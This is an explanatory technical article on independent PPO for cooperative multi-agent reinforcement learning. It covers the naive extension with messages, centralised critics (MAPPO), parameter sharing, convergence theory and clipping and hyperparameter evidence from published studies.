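# Independent PPO with messages in cooperative multi-agent tasks, and when a centralised critic is needed

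## Cooperative tasks, PPO and the naive extension

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. In a cooperative task, such as routing packets through a network or coordinating a fleet of vehicles, all agents receive the same reward.

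The simplest way to train a team of agents is to run a separate copy of a single-agent algorithm for each agent. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves an agent in deliberately small steps, is a common choice. With one learner per agent, it is called independent PPO (IPPO). If the agents can also send messages, the easiest way to use them is to add the messages each agent receives to its observations. The naive extension of PPO consists only of independent learners, a common reward and messages in the observations. It has no coordination mechanism, meaning nothing else that makes one agent's choice of action or learning update depend on another's.

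*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests PPO on several team tasks, including a small one called Reference. It belongs to a family of two-dimensional "particle worlds" introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017). In Reference, two agents move around a flat square that contains several landmarks. Each agent has to reach a particular landmark, but only its partner can observe which one, so neither can solve its half alone. The agents have to signal each other's targets and settle on what the signals mean, and their only feedback is a single shared reward. If agent 1 sends a sensible signal and agent 2 walks the wrong way, the reward drops for both, and agent 1's training pushes it away from the sensible signal.

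Can separate learners get there by reading each other's messages, or does training need some component that observes both agents at once?

### The formal model

Researchers usually write such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. There are $n$ agents and a set of states $s$, where a state is a full description of the situation. At each step $t$, agent $i$ picks an action $a_{i,t}$, and the actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$. Three functions then determine what happens:

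- The transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- The reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives one number, $r_t$, for the whole team.
- The observation function gives the probability of each combination of observations $(o_{1,t}, \dots, o_{n,t})$, one per agent.

In Reference the state includes both agents' positions and both targets. Agent 1's observation contains agent 2's target and leaves out its own.

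Because one observation rarely reveals the state, an agent does better to act on its history, the record $h_{i,t}$ of everything it has observed and done so far. If a partner signals the target once and then falls silent, an agent without memory has lost the information by the next step. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ turns agent $i$'s history into probabilities over its actions. The team's joint policy is the product of the separate ones:

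$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

The product means that, given their histories, the agents make their random choices separately. The goal is a joint policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

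Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in general. In Amato's example, four agents each have four actions and five possible observations and act for ten steps, and the number of deterministic joint policies has more than 23 million digits. No practical method searches all of them. Methods like PPO start from a random joint policy and improve it gradually, so it matters a lot which policy they end up with.

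In the particle worlds, an agent's action can include a signal, which the environment passes into the other agents' observations. A task with messages is therefore still a Dec-POMDP, with larger action and observation sets, and running IPPO on the Reference task is already the naive extension.

### Policies, critics and advantages

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It represents the policy, also called the actor, as a neural network with weights $\theta$, lets it act, and then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out well more probable. To judge how well an action turned out, PPO compares the result with the estimate of a second network, the critic or value function $V(h)$, which predicts the return still to come from a given point. The agent needs the critic only during training.

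The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same point:

$$A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - V(h),$$

where $Q(h, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and following the policy from then on. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of actions with negative advantage. Subtracting $V$ reduces the noise in this signal and, since $V$ does not depend on the action chosen, leaves the average update unchanged.

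Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it from what happened. The usual recipe is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for tasks with a single agent. It begins with the one-step surprise, the amount by which a step went better than the critic had predicted:

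$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

It then adds up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the advantage estimate gives to later surprises. Suppose a team earns a single reward of 1 at the end of a three-step episode, $\gamma = 1$, and the critic's estimates at the three steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The surprises are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0$, the first action gets an advantage of 0.1, the critic's second estimate minus its first. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets 0.5, the actual return of 1 minus the critic's first estimate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it gets about 0.47.

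At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate gives the right update on average however bad the critic is, but it is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the episode. At $\lambda = 0$, it is much less noisy but wrong whenever the critic is wrong. The critic is purely a baseline only at $\lambda = 1$. At the values people use in practice, an inaccurate critic also biases the policy's updates somewhat, so a better critic can help a team by reducing bias as well as noise.

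### The PPO objective

A plain policy-gradient method collects a batch of experience, takes one step and throws the batch away. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, takes many steps on the same batch. The danger is that the policy drifts away from the one that generated the data, so that the advantages no longer describe it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action taken,

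$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

which equals 1 before the first step, and it maximises the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function cuts the ratio off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$; a typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

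Suppose an agent in Reference sent the signal "red" when its old policy gave that signal a probability of 0.25, and the estimated advantage was +2. After a few gradient steps the probability has risen to 0.35, a ratio of 1.4. The unclipped term is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if the probability rises further, so this sample no longer contributes a gradient. If the advantage is instead −2 at the same ratio, the signal has become more likely although it did badly. The two terms are then −2.8 and −2.4, and the minimum is the unclipped −2.8, so the gradient lowers the probability. Clipping therefore limits how much a change in the ratio can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it.

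Clipping does not cap the ratio. The same network produces the probabilities for every situation, so updates for other samples can push this ratio to 1.5 or beyond. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore describes clipping as a limit on the objective's incentive, not a safety guarantee. Clipping still helps a great deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

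PPO trains the critic by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the returns. Many implementations also give the policy a small bonus for keeping its action choices random, which keeps it exploring.

### The algorithm of the naive extension

The naive extension gives every agent $i$ its own policy $\pi_i$ and critic $V_i$, both with some memory of earlier inputs. It then repeats the following steps.

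1. Play a batch of joint episodes. At each step, append the messages that have reached agent $i$ to its own observation, which gives the input $x_{i,t} = (o_{i,t}, m_{-i,t})$. Each agent samples its action, including any message of its own, from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid x_{i,t})$.
2. Store every agent's inputs and actions, together with the single team reward $r_t$.
3. Set the critic's input to $z_{i,t} = x_{i,t}$. **(MAPPO changes this line, and only this line: $z_{i,t}$ becomes the global state, or all agents' observations together.)**
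4. Compute each agent's surprises from the team reward, $\delta_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma V_i(z_{i,t+1}) - V_i(z_{i,t})$, and sum them with GAE into its advantages $\hat{A}_{i,t}$.
5. Update each policy for several passes over the batch with the clipped objective, using agent $i$'s own ratios and advantages.
6. Update each critic towards the returns that followed $z_{i,t}$.
7. Discard the batch and go back to step 1 with the new policies.

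A message can be a signal that the sender learns to choose, as in Reference, or a copy of the sender's observation. If the sender chooses the message, step 5 trains it like any other action. The team reward is the sender's only feedback on how the receiver used it.

Step 4 simplifies by treating the reward as the consequence of each agent's own action, although it depends on what the whole team did. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) wrote down IPPO in this form in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, and they state that the team reward stands in for an individual one. They used $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. With those values, a temporal-difference error ten steps after an action still counts towards that action's advantage at 54% of its size, so the advantage also includes much of the effect of what teammates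 do in the meantime.

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) is the version with a centralised critic. It changes step 3 but not the policies' inputs, so the agents can act without the global state after training. When the global state is the same for every agent and the agents share one critic, step 4 gives them all the same advantage.

### Four designs

The policy's inputs and the critic's inputs are separate design choices, but discussions of "centralised" training often conflate them. The table shows the four relevant designs.

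| Design | Input to each policy | Input to the critic (training only) | Choice of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Own observations | Own observations | Each agent separately |
| Naive extension | Own observations and others' messages | The same as the policy | Each agent separately |
| MAPPO | Own observations | Global state, or all agents' observations | Each agent separately |
| One joint policy | All agents' observations | All agents' observations | One choice for the whole team |

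Where the task itself delivers messages, MAPPO's policies receive them too, and the design becomes the naive extension with a better-informed critic.

After training, IPPO and MAPPO agents can act with no connection between them. The naive extension needs a working message channel for as long as the team operates. A joint policy needs a central controller with fast access to every agent, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions.

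If the messages carry everything each agent has observed, all policies in the naive extension act on the same information as a joint policy would, but each agent still samples its action independently. For example, if two agents have to go to different doors and either assignment will do, a joint policy can choose at random between the two assignments, whereas separate policies that each choose either door with equal probability will pick the same one half the time. Agents with complete shared information can still, in principle, perform as well as the best joint policy, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal and they can follow it without randomising, with agent 1 always going left and agent 2 always going right. However, sharing observations does not guarantee that agents learning separately will arrive at such a convention, or that it will be a good one.

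### Shared weights

IPPO as published is less independent than its name suggests. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one set of policy weights and one set of critic weights for all agents, a practice known as parameter sharing. Yu and colleagues did the same in every task where the agents had identical observation and action spaces. Agents with shared weights can still behave differently, because they receive different observations, often with an identity number added. But each update draws on the whole team's experience and changes every agent's policy. Amato calls such implementations "not technically decentralized" and groups them with methods that train centrally. On a strict reading, parameter sharing is a coordination mechanism, because it ties every agent's update to everyone else's.

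Sharing weights between agents can make a large difference. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO with and without shared weights on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles scored by win rate. With separate networks, the median win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on one hard map, but only from 100% to 99.1% on an easy one. Part of the gap is probably due to data, since a shared network learns from every agent's experience and a separate network learns from only one agent's. The result is for MAPPO, but it is a reason to check whether the agents shared weights when assessing any claim that independent PPO works. Robots that have to learn in the field, with no common training phase, cannot share weights.

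### Where the question came from

The idea of independent learners dates from the early 1990s. In 1993 Tan compared them with cooperating learners. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Tan found that sharing policies or experience generally helped, while sharing extra sensory information could interfere with learning. The second finding is an early form of much of the later argument about critics that receive too much information.

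In 2017 two groups popularised the centralised critic. Lowe and colleagues argued that ordinary methods suit teams poorly because each agent's problem keeps changing as its teammates learn, and the noise in its learning signal grows with team size. They gave each agent a critic that took in all agents' observations and actions. On a task where a listener has to walk to a target that only the speaker knows, the listener reached it 84% of the time with their method and 17% with an ordinary actor-critic learner. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a single critic on the full state and the joint action. They also tested an independent version, which already had shared weights and identity numbers, and described it as "merely a baseline algorithm".

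For a few years, most new methods assumed that training should exploit team-wide information. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO, whose critics received only local observations, matched or beat leading centralised methods, including an early version of MAPPO, on several hard SMAC maps. Yu and colleagues carefully tuned MAPPO and found that it and IPPO performed about equally well on most maps. On the particle-world tasks, including Reference and the speaker-listener task, IPPO ended at most slightly below MAPPO. The two agents in the speaker-listener task had separate networks, but the training settings differed from those of 2017, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 2017 scores.

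IPPO receives no more information than the independent learners that had performed so badly, so its better results must come from how it learns. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected that clipping was responsible. When they removed it from both the policy and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they examined, and using a lower learning rate in place of clipping did not restore performance.

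## How separate updates improve a shared reward, and the settings that keep them stable

Clipping limits how far an update goes, but it doesn't explain why the updates go in a useful direction. Each IPPO agent adjusts its policy using its own inputs, its own actions and a reward that depends on every agent. For small enough steps, these $n$ adjustments add up to an improvement for the team, as a few lines of calculus show.

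### One gradient term per agent

Let $\tau$ be a complete episode, including everything that all the agents observed and did, and let $G(\tau)$ be its discounted return. The expected return $J$ is the average of $G$ over all possible episodes, weighted by the probability $P(\tau)$ that the team's policies produce them. Since the derivative of $P$ equals $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\nabla \log P(\tau)\,\big].$$

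$P(\tau)$ is a long product. Some of its factors belong to the environment: the starting state, the transitions and the observations. The others are the agents' action probabilities. Because the joint policy is a product of individual policies, taking the logarithm turns it into a sum:

$$\log P(\tau) = \text{(environment terms)} + \sum_t \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid h_{j,t}).$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta_i$, the weights of agent $i$. The environment terms do not depend on those weights. If every agent has its own network, neither do the teammates' action probabilities. Only agent $i$'s terms survive:

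$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

Agent $i$ can compute everything inside the brackets from its own history, its own actions and the shared return. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues used this argument in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000) to prove that separate learners make exactly the same weight changes as a central learner that holds all the networks and histories, if both start from the same weights and process the same episodes.

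Suppose two agents each have a button, and the team receives a reward of 1 if both press and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 presses with probability $p = 0.5$ and agent 2 with probability $q = 0.6$, so the expected reward is $pq = 0.3$ and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $q = 0.6$. Agent 1 can estimate this derivative without access to $q$ or agent 2's actions. Over many rounds, its reward averages 0.6 when it presses and 0 when it does not, and the difference between these averages is the derivative.

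The derivation still holds when agents exchange messages, because a message that agent $i$ receives is part of its history $h_{i,t}$ and a message that it chooses to send is part of its action $a_{i,t}$. The naive extension therefore follows the team gradient too. When the agents start on a new batch, every ratio in PPO's objective equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so the first gradient step follows the formula above with the advantage estimate in place of the return.

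In practice, the agents have to learn simultaneously, as Peshkin and colleagues point out. If agent 2 keeps updating while agent 1 is still learning from old episodes, those episodes no longer describe agent 1's current team. The formula is also right only on average. Agent 1 gets no reward on 40% of the occasions when it correctly presses, and this kind of noise tends to grow as more teammates affect the return, though a critic can reduce it.

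### Where the climb stops

A gradient method stops where the gradient vanishes. For a team, this means that no agent can raise the return by slightly changing its own policy. Game theorists use a stronger condition. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy in any way at all while the others keep theirs:

$$J(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

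where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can improve on it. Much worse equilibria can exist as well, in which two or more agents would have to change together to do better.

The relation between Nash equilibria and local optima depends on how flexible the policies are. Peshkin and colleagues showed that every strict Nash equilibrium, one in which any change by a single agent lowers the return, is a local optimum for gradient learning. But a local optimum need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents' policies have one adjustable weight each, and agent 2's weight is held fixed. The return, as a function of agent 1's weight, may have two peaks of different heights. If agent 1 is at the lower peak and agent 2 cannot improve the return by changing its own weight, learning stops, although agent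 1 could do better alone by jumping to the higher peak. Neural-network policies can have this problem, so for them the gradient argument guarantees only a local optimum.

The early experiments were nevertheless encouraging. In a small coordination task with a safe but inferior option, all ten runs ended close to the best possible value. Peshkin and colleagues also trained two agents to play soccer against a scripted opponent on a six-by-five grid. Each agent observed only who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring cells. They compared separate policy-gradient learners with a central learner that received both agents' observations and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The central learner did well in some runs and badly in others, while the separate learners did considerably better. The separate learners also relied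 on passing the ball, and removing that option worsened their results against the two opponents that played with any purpose. Against teams with more than two attackers, however, they usually ended up rushing to their own goal and staying there.

### The convergence theorems and their assumptions

Theorists have since worked out how fast independent learners reach an equilibrium, mostly for Markov potential games. In these games, whenever one agent changes its policy, its expected return changes by exactly as much as a single function called the potential. Agents may have different rewards, but in a cooperative task they all share one, so the team return is the potential.

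Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that if every agent runs policy gradient on its own return, the team performs gradient ascent on the potential. The main difficulty was showing that this ascent stops at an equilibrium. For a single agent with a separate probability for each action in each state, a policy with zero gradient is known to be optimal, provided that learning keeps reaching every state. With several agents, this still holds for each agent when the others stay fixed. So at a point with zero gradient, each agent's policy is optimal given its teammates' policies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The paper states explicitly that its argument does not guarantee the best equilibrium.

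If the agents know their exact gradients, they come within a tolerance $\kappa$ of an equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\kappa^2$. If they estimate the gradients from sampled episodes, the number is proportional to $1/\kappa^6$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 64. The theorem also assumes the following:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and each policy is a table of probabilities and not a neural network.
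- All agents observe the full state.
- All agents update at the same time, with a step size of $(1-\gamma)^3 / (2 n \gamma A)$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any agent has.

The second assumption rules out the Reference task, which is difficult because each agent cannot observe its own target. The third requires a step size far smaller than those used in practice, about $10^{-8}$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, five agents and ten actions. The division by $n$ reappears below in a form that does matter in practice. The theorem guarantees only that some iteration is close to an equilibrium, not necessarily the last one.

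Later papers improved the rates. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes the explicit dependence on the number of states and brings the sampled version down to $1/\kappa^5$, with function approximation in place of tables. Other papers study the natural policy gradient, a close relative of PPO that measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the weights. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that independent learners reach an equilibrium with it, but assumes that an oracle gives each agent its true advantages. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of iterations to the order of $1/\kappa$, again with exact evaluation of the policies.

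Several of these guarantees have gaps. According to *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022), early results on the natural gradient required the points where learning can stop to be isolated from one another. Any task in which some choice makes no difference to the return fails this condition, because it has continuous ranges of such points. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), which studies environments that change in response to the agents' policies, leaves open whether a finite-time guarantee for the final policy extends beyond a special class of games. One result, in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), does reach the best joint policy with a modified PPO, but the method relies on dependence between the agents, which makes it a coordination mechanism.

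Partial observability is the hardest gap to close. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an algorithm in which agents reach an approximate equilibrium without communicating, each using only its own observations and actions. Its complexity does not grow exponentially with the number of agents, unlike that of earlier methods that pool everyone's information. The result assumes that each agent has a private part of the state that only its own actions affect, and that the agents interact only through the reward. It also assumes that old observations lose their relevance exponentially fast, so a policy that uses a short window of recent history is nearly as good as one that remembers everything.

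Messages break the assumption about private states, because what one agent sends changes what another observes. So none of these theorems covers the naive extension as used in practice, with neural networks, partial observations, messages and PPO. They do support the general picture that independent learners improve the team objective and converge to some equilibrium, but they don't guarantee which one.

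### Larger steps and the joint ratio

The improvement from separate updates depends on small steps. Suppose two agents each control a heater in the same room. The room needs 10 kilowatts, and the reward is minus the squared distance from that total. Both heaters start at 0, so the reward is −100. If each agent adds 1 kilowatt, the reward rises to −64. But if each agent moves to the setting that would be best with the other heater still at 0, both choose 10, the room receives 20, and the reward is −100 again. Knowing each other's current setting would not prevent this, because both agents change at the same time. With $n$ heaters starting at 0, an equal step by every agent improves the reward only if it is smaller than $20/n$ kilowatts. Leonardos and colleagues also divide their step size by $n$.

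PPO is exposed to this problem because it takes many gradient steps on one batch. Throughout those steps, the data reflect how the teammates behaved before the update. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the difference in two formulas. The objective that an independent agent improves weights the old advantages by

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\;\pi_{-i}^{\text{old}}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

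whereas the team's true objective after the update requires

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\;\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

IPPO's objective and the joint objective agree to first order, so small steps are safe, but they diverge as the teammates' new policies move away from the old ones. *Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2022) concludes that improving IPPO's objective may fail to improve the joint policy, and proposes replacing clipping with penalties on each agent's policy change.

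The size of the mismatch depends on the size of the team. The joint ratio, the factor by which the probability of a whole joint action changes, is the product of the individual ratios:

$$\frac{\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{i,t}.$$

If each agent moves its ratio to the edge of the clipping range, the joint ratio grows exponentially with $n$.

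| Agents | Joint ratio if each ratio is 1.05 | Joint ratio if each ratio is 1.1 | Joint ratio if each ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 27 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 137 |

If each agent in a team of 27 can make an action 20% more likely, the team can make some joint actions about 137 times as likely. To keep the joint ratio at 1.2, each agent's ratio would have to stay below about 1.037 in a team of five and 1.007 in a team of 27.

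This is the worst case. If each agent's ratio were equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, independently of the others, the joint ratio would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for five agents and 1.4 for 27. But the ratios are not independent, because all the agents receive the same reward. After an unusually good moment, most of them have a positive advantage, and their updates raise the probabilities of their actions from that moment together. The actual changes probably lie between the two calculations.

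Clipping also does not keep the individual ratios strictly within its range. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, measured the ratios on a SMAC map with five agents. The ratios exceeded 1.2 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and reached 1.6 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, and they spread further with each additional pass over the batch.

### Does a bound on each agent protect the team?

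Sun and Devlin's group also tried to put the use of separate ratios on a theoretical footing. The starting point is a theorem behind PPO for a single agent. Let $\alpha$ be the largest amount of probability that an update shifts between actions in any state, and let $\xi$ be the largest possible size of an advantage. Then the new return is at least the return that the old data predict, minus a penalty of

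$$\frac{4\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The predicted gain shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough update in a good direction is certain to help. The theorem assumes that the environment stays the same during the update. This assumption is false when there are several agents, because each agent's teammates are part of its environment and are updating too.

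Sun and colleagues split the change in each agent's environment into one part per teammate and derived a new bound. Here $\alpha$ is the total policy change, summed over all $n$ agents. An agent's return changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j - \frac{2n\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\Big),$$

where $U_j$ is the gain that the data predict from agent $j$'s change. They draw two conclusions. The quantity to control is the total change across the team, and clipping each agent's ratio controls it, as long as the clipping range gets smaller as the team grows.

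The formula does not support the paper's description of the result as a guarantee of steady improvement. The penalty is proportional to $\alpha$, not $\alpha^2$. The predicted gains $U_j$ sum to at most $2\xi\alpha$, because each is a shift in probabilities multiplied by an advantage no larger than $\xi$. With five agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is 495 times that maximum. Making the update smaller does not help, since both quantities shrink at the same rate. For realistic settings, the bound therefore never guarantees an improvement. The gradient argument is still the reason to expect small updates to help.

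Their measurements are more useful than the bound. With clipping at 0.1, the average change in each agent's policy stayed below 0.2 (on a scale where 1 is a complete change). Without clipping, the changes spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8. At a fixed clipping range, the total change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. On the maps they tested, $\epsilon = 0.1$ gave higher returns than larger values. At 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon levelled off, especially with ten or more agents. They recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for maps with 10 and 27 agents, and warn that 0.01 is too small for teams of five or eight because the policies barely change.

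The same experiments included a version of PPO that clips the joint ratio. On maps with 10 and 27 agents, it beat separate clipping at every clipping value tested. However, it makes each agent's update depend on how much the others have changed, so it is no longer independent learning. Sun and colleagues suspect that dividing the permitted change evenly among the agents is not a good way to allocate it.

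### Clipping and the other training settings

The clipping tests by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues fit this account. Clipping the policy's updates was essential, while clipping the critic's updates helped only on some maps. Lowering the learning rate did not work as a substitute, plausibly because it slows every update, including the harmless ones, while clipping acts only on samples whose probabilities have already moved a long way. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses the occasional update that would wreck the team's performance, though they did not measure this directly.

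Yu and colleagues did the most detailed study of the remaining settings, varying one factor at a time with MAPPO, mostly on SMAC.

| Setting | Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over each batch | At most 10 on hard tasks, 15 on easy ones | 15 passes led to poor policies, particularly on two very hard maps; 5 or 10 worked well |
| Mini-batches (pieces into which each batch is split) | Avoid splitting | No splitting was best on 22 of 23 maps; with four pieces, MAPPO failed on every map selected for the test |
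| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | Below 0.2 | 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final results with less variation; 0.2 and above often ended lower |
| Scale of the critic's targets | Normalise with a running mean and standard deviation | Never hurt; essential on a particle-world task whose returns range from below −200 to 0 |
| Batch size | Large, then tune | Below a critical size, which differs by task, final performance was poor; above it, more data brought little and sometimes wasted samples |

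Yu and colleagues suggest that the limits on passes and clipping work because they slow down the change in each agent's teammates. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain the results in the table. The important quantity is how far the policies move before the team collects new data, which depends on several settings together. Five passes over an unsplit batch make five gradient steps, while fifteen passes over a batch split into four make sixty, all using the same data from the teammates' earlier policies.

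The advice on clipping conflicts less than it appears to, because the studies reuse their data to different degrees. Yu and colleagues recommend a range below 0.2, but their final settings use exactly 0.2 on 19 of the 22 maps they list, including the one with 27 agents, where MAPPO won 93.8% of its battles. They made only five passes over each unsplit batch on that map, so the ratios probably had little time to drift. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also used 0.2, and made a single pass over the data on 12 of their 17 maps. Sun and colleagues measured the total policy change over a first update of 100 passes, and a much tighter clip is a reasonable precaution with that much reuse.

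It is therefore reasonable to start with five passes, no splitting and a clipping range of 0.1 to 0.2, and to watch the ratios, including the joint ratio, during training. If they spread widely, fewer passes or a tighter clip should help. Sun and colleagues mention a third option, which is to stop the passes once the ratios move beyond a threshold. This has worked well for single agents, but they did not test it with multiple agents.

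No single batch size suits every task. Yu and colleagues collected 3,200 environment steps per update for SMAC and the particle worlds, and 100,000 for Hanabi, a card game in which players must infer their own cards from what others do. On two easy tasks, Reference and speaker-listener, every number of passes and mini-batches they tried led to the same final return, and 15 passes were the fastest. A good result on these tasks is therefore little evidence that the same settings will work on a harder one.

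All these experiments used MAPPO, discrete actions and, on SMAC, shared weights. IPPO updates its policies in the same way, so the advice on passes and clipping should also apply to it, but its critic's settings may need more care because the critic receives less information.

### What parameter sharing changes

Sharing weights alters the gradient derivation only slightly. When all agents use one network, every agent's terms depend on the same weights $\theta$, and the team gradient becomes their sum:

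$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

The update still climbs the team return, but only among the joint policies that a single network can represent.

The main benefit of sharing weights is more data, because a batch of 3,200 steps from a team of ten gives the shared network 32,000 samples. Shared weights did better than separate networks on all ten SMAC maps where Yu and colleagues compared them, and the gap was large on several. On a map with five marines against six, the median win rate was 89.1% for shared weights and 44.4% for separate networks. On one with six hydralisks against eight zealots, it was 88.3% for shared weights and 11.4% for separate networks. Both versions trained for the same number of environment steps, so separate networks might recover some of the difference with more training.

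Sharing weights also makes training less stable. One gradient step changes all $n$ policies in a similar way, so the individual ratios are more likely to move together, and the joint ratio is more likely to approach the worst case in the table above. The reasons for using few passes and modest clipping are therefore at least as strong with shared weights as without them.

*Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) notes that shared weights improve efficiency and scale well, but can prevent agents from taking up distinct roles. The usual remedy is the identity number mentioned earlier. Separate networks allow any division of labour but have many more weights to train. Selective sharing is a compromise between the two, as are hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the weights of each agent's policy from a description of that agent.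 If agents have different observations or actions, like the speaker and the listener, separate networks are the simple choice.

Messages make the agents' inputs more alike, which can stop a shared network from telling the agents apart. If every agent broadcasts its full observation and each agent's input lists all the observations in the same fixed order, the inputs are identical. A shared network then gives every agent the same action probabilities, even if the task requires them to act differently. Placing each agent's own observation first, or adding its identity number, is enough to distinguish the agents.

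## What messages in the observations can and cannot do

In the naive extension, a message is a few extra numbers in an agent's input. The source of those numbers determines how hard the team's learning problem is and whether the agents still learn independently.

### Fixed, learned and differentiable messages

The simplest option is to fix the content of the messages in advance. Each agent broadcasts its own observation, or the move it intends to make next, and the others append the message to their own observations. The sender doesn't have to learn what to send, and the receiver learns to act on a longer observation in the usual way.

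The agents can also learn what to send, picking a symbol from a small alphabet as a second action, as they do in Reference. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). They built it on Q-learning, but a PPO version needs only a second set of outputs on the policy network.

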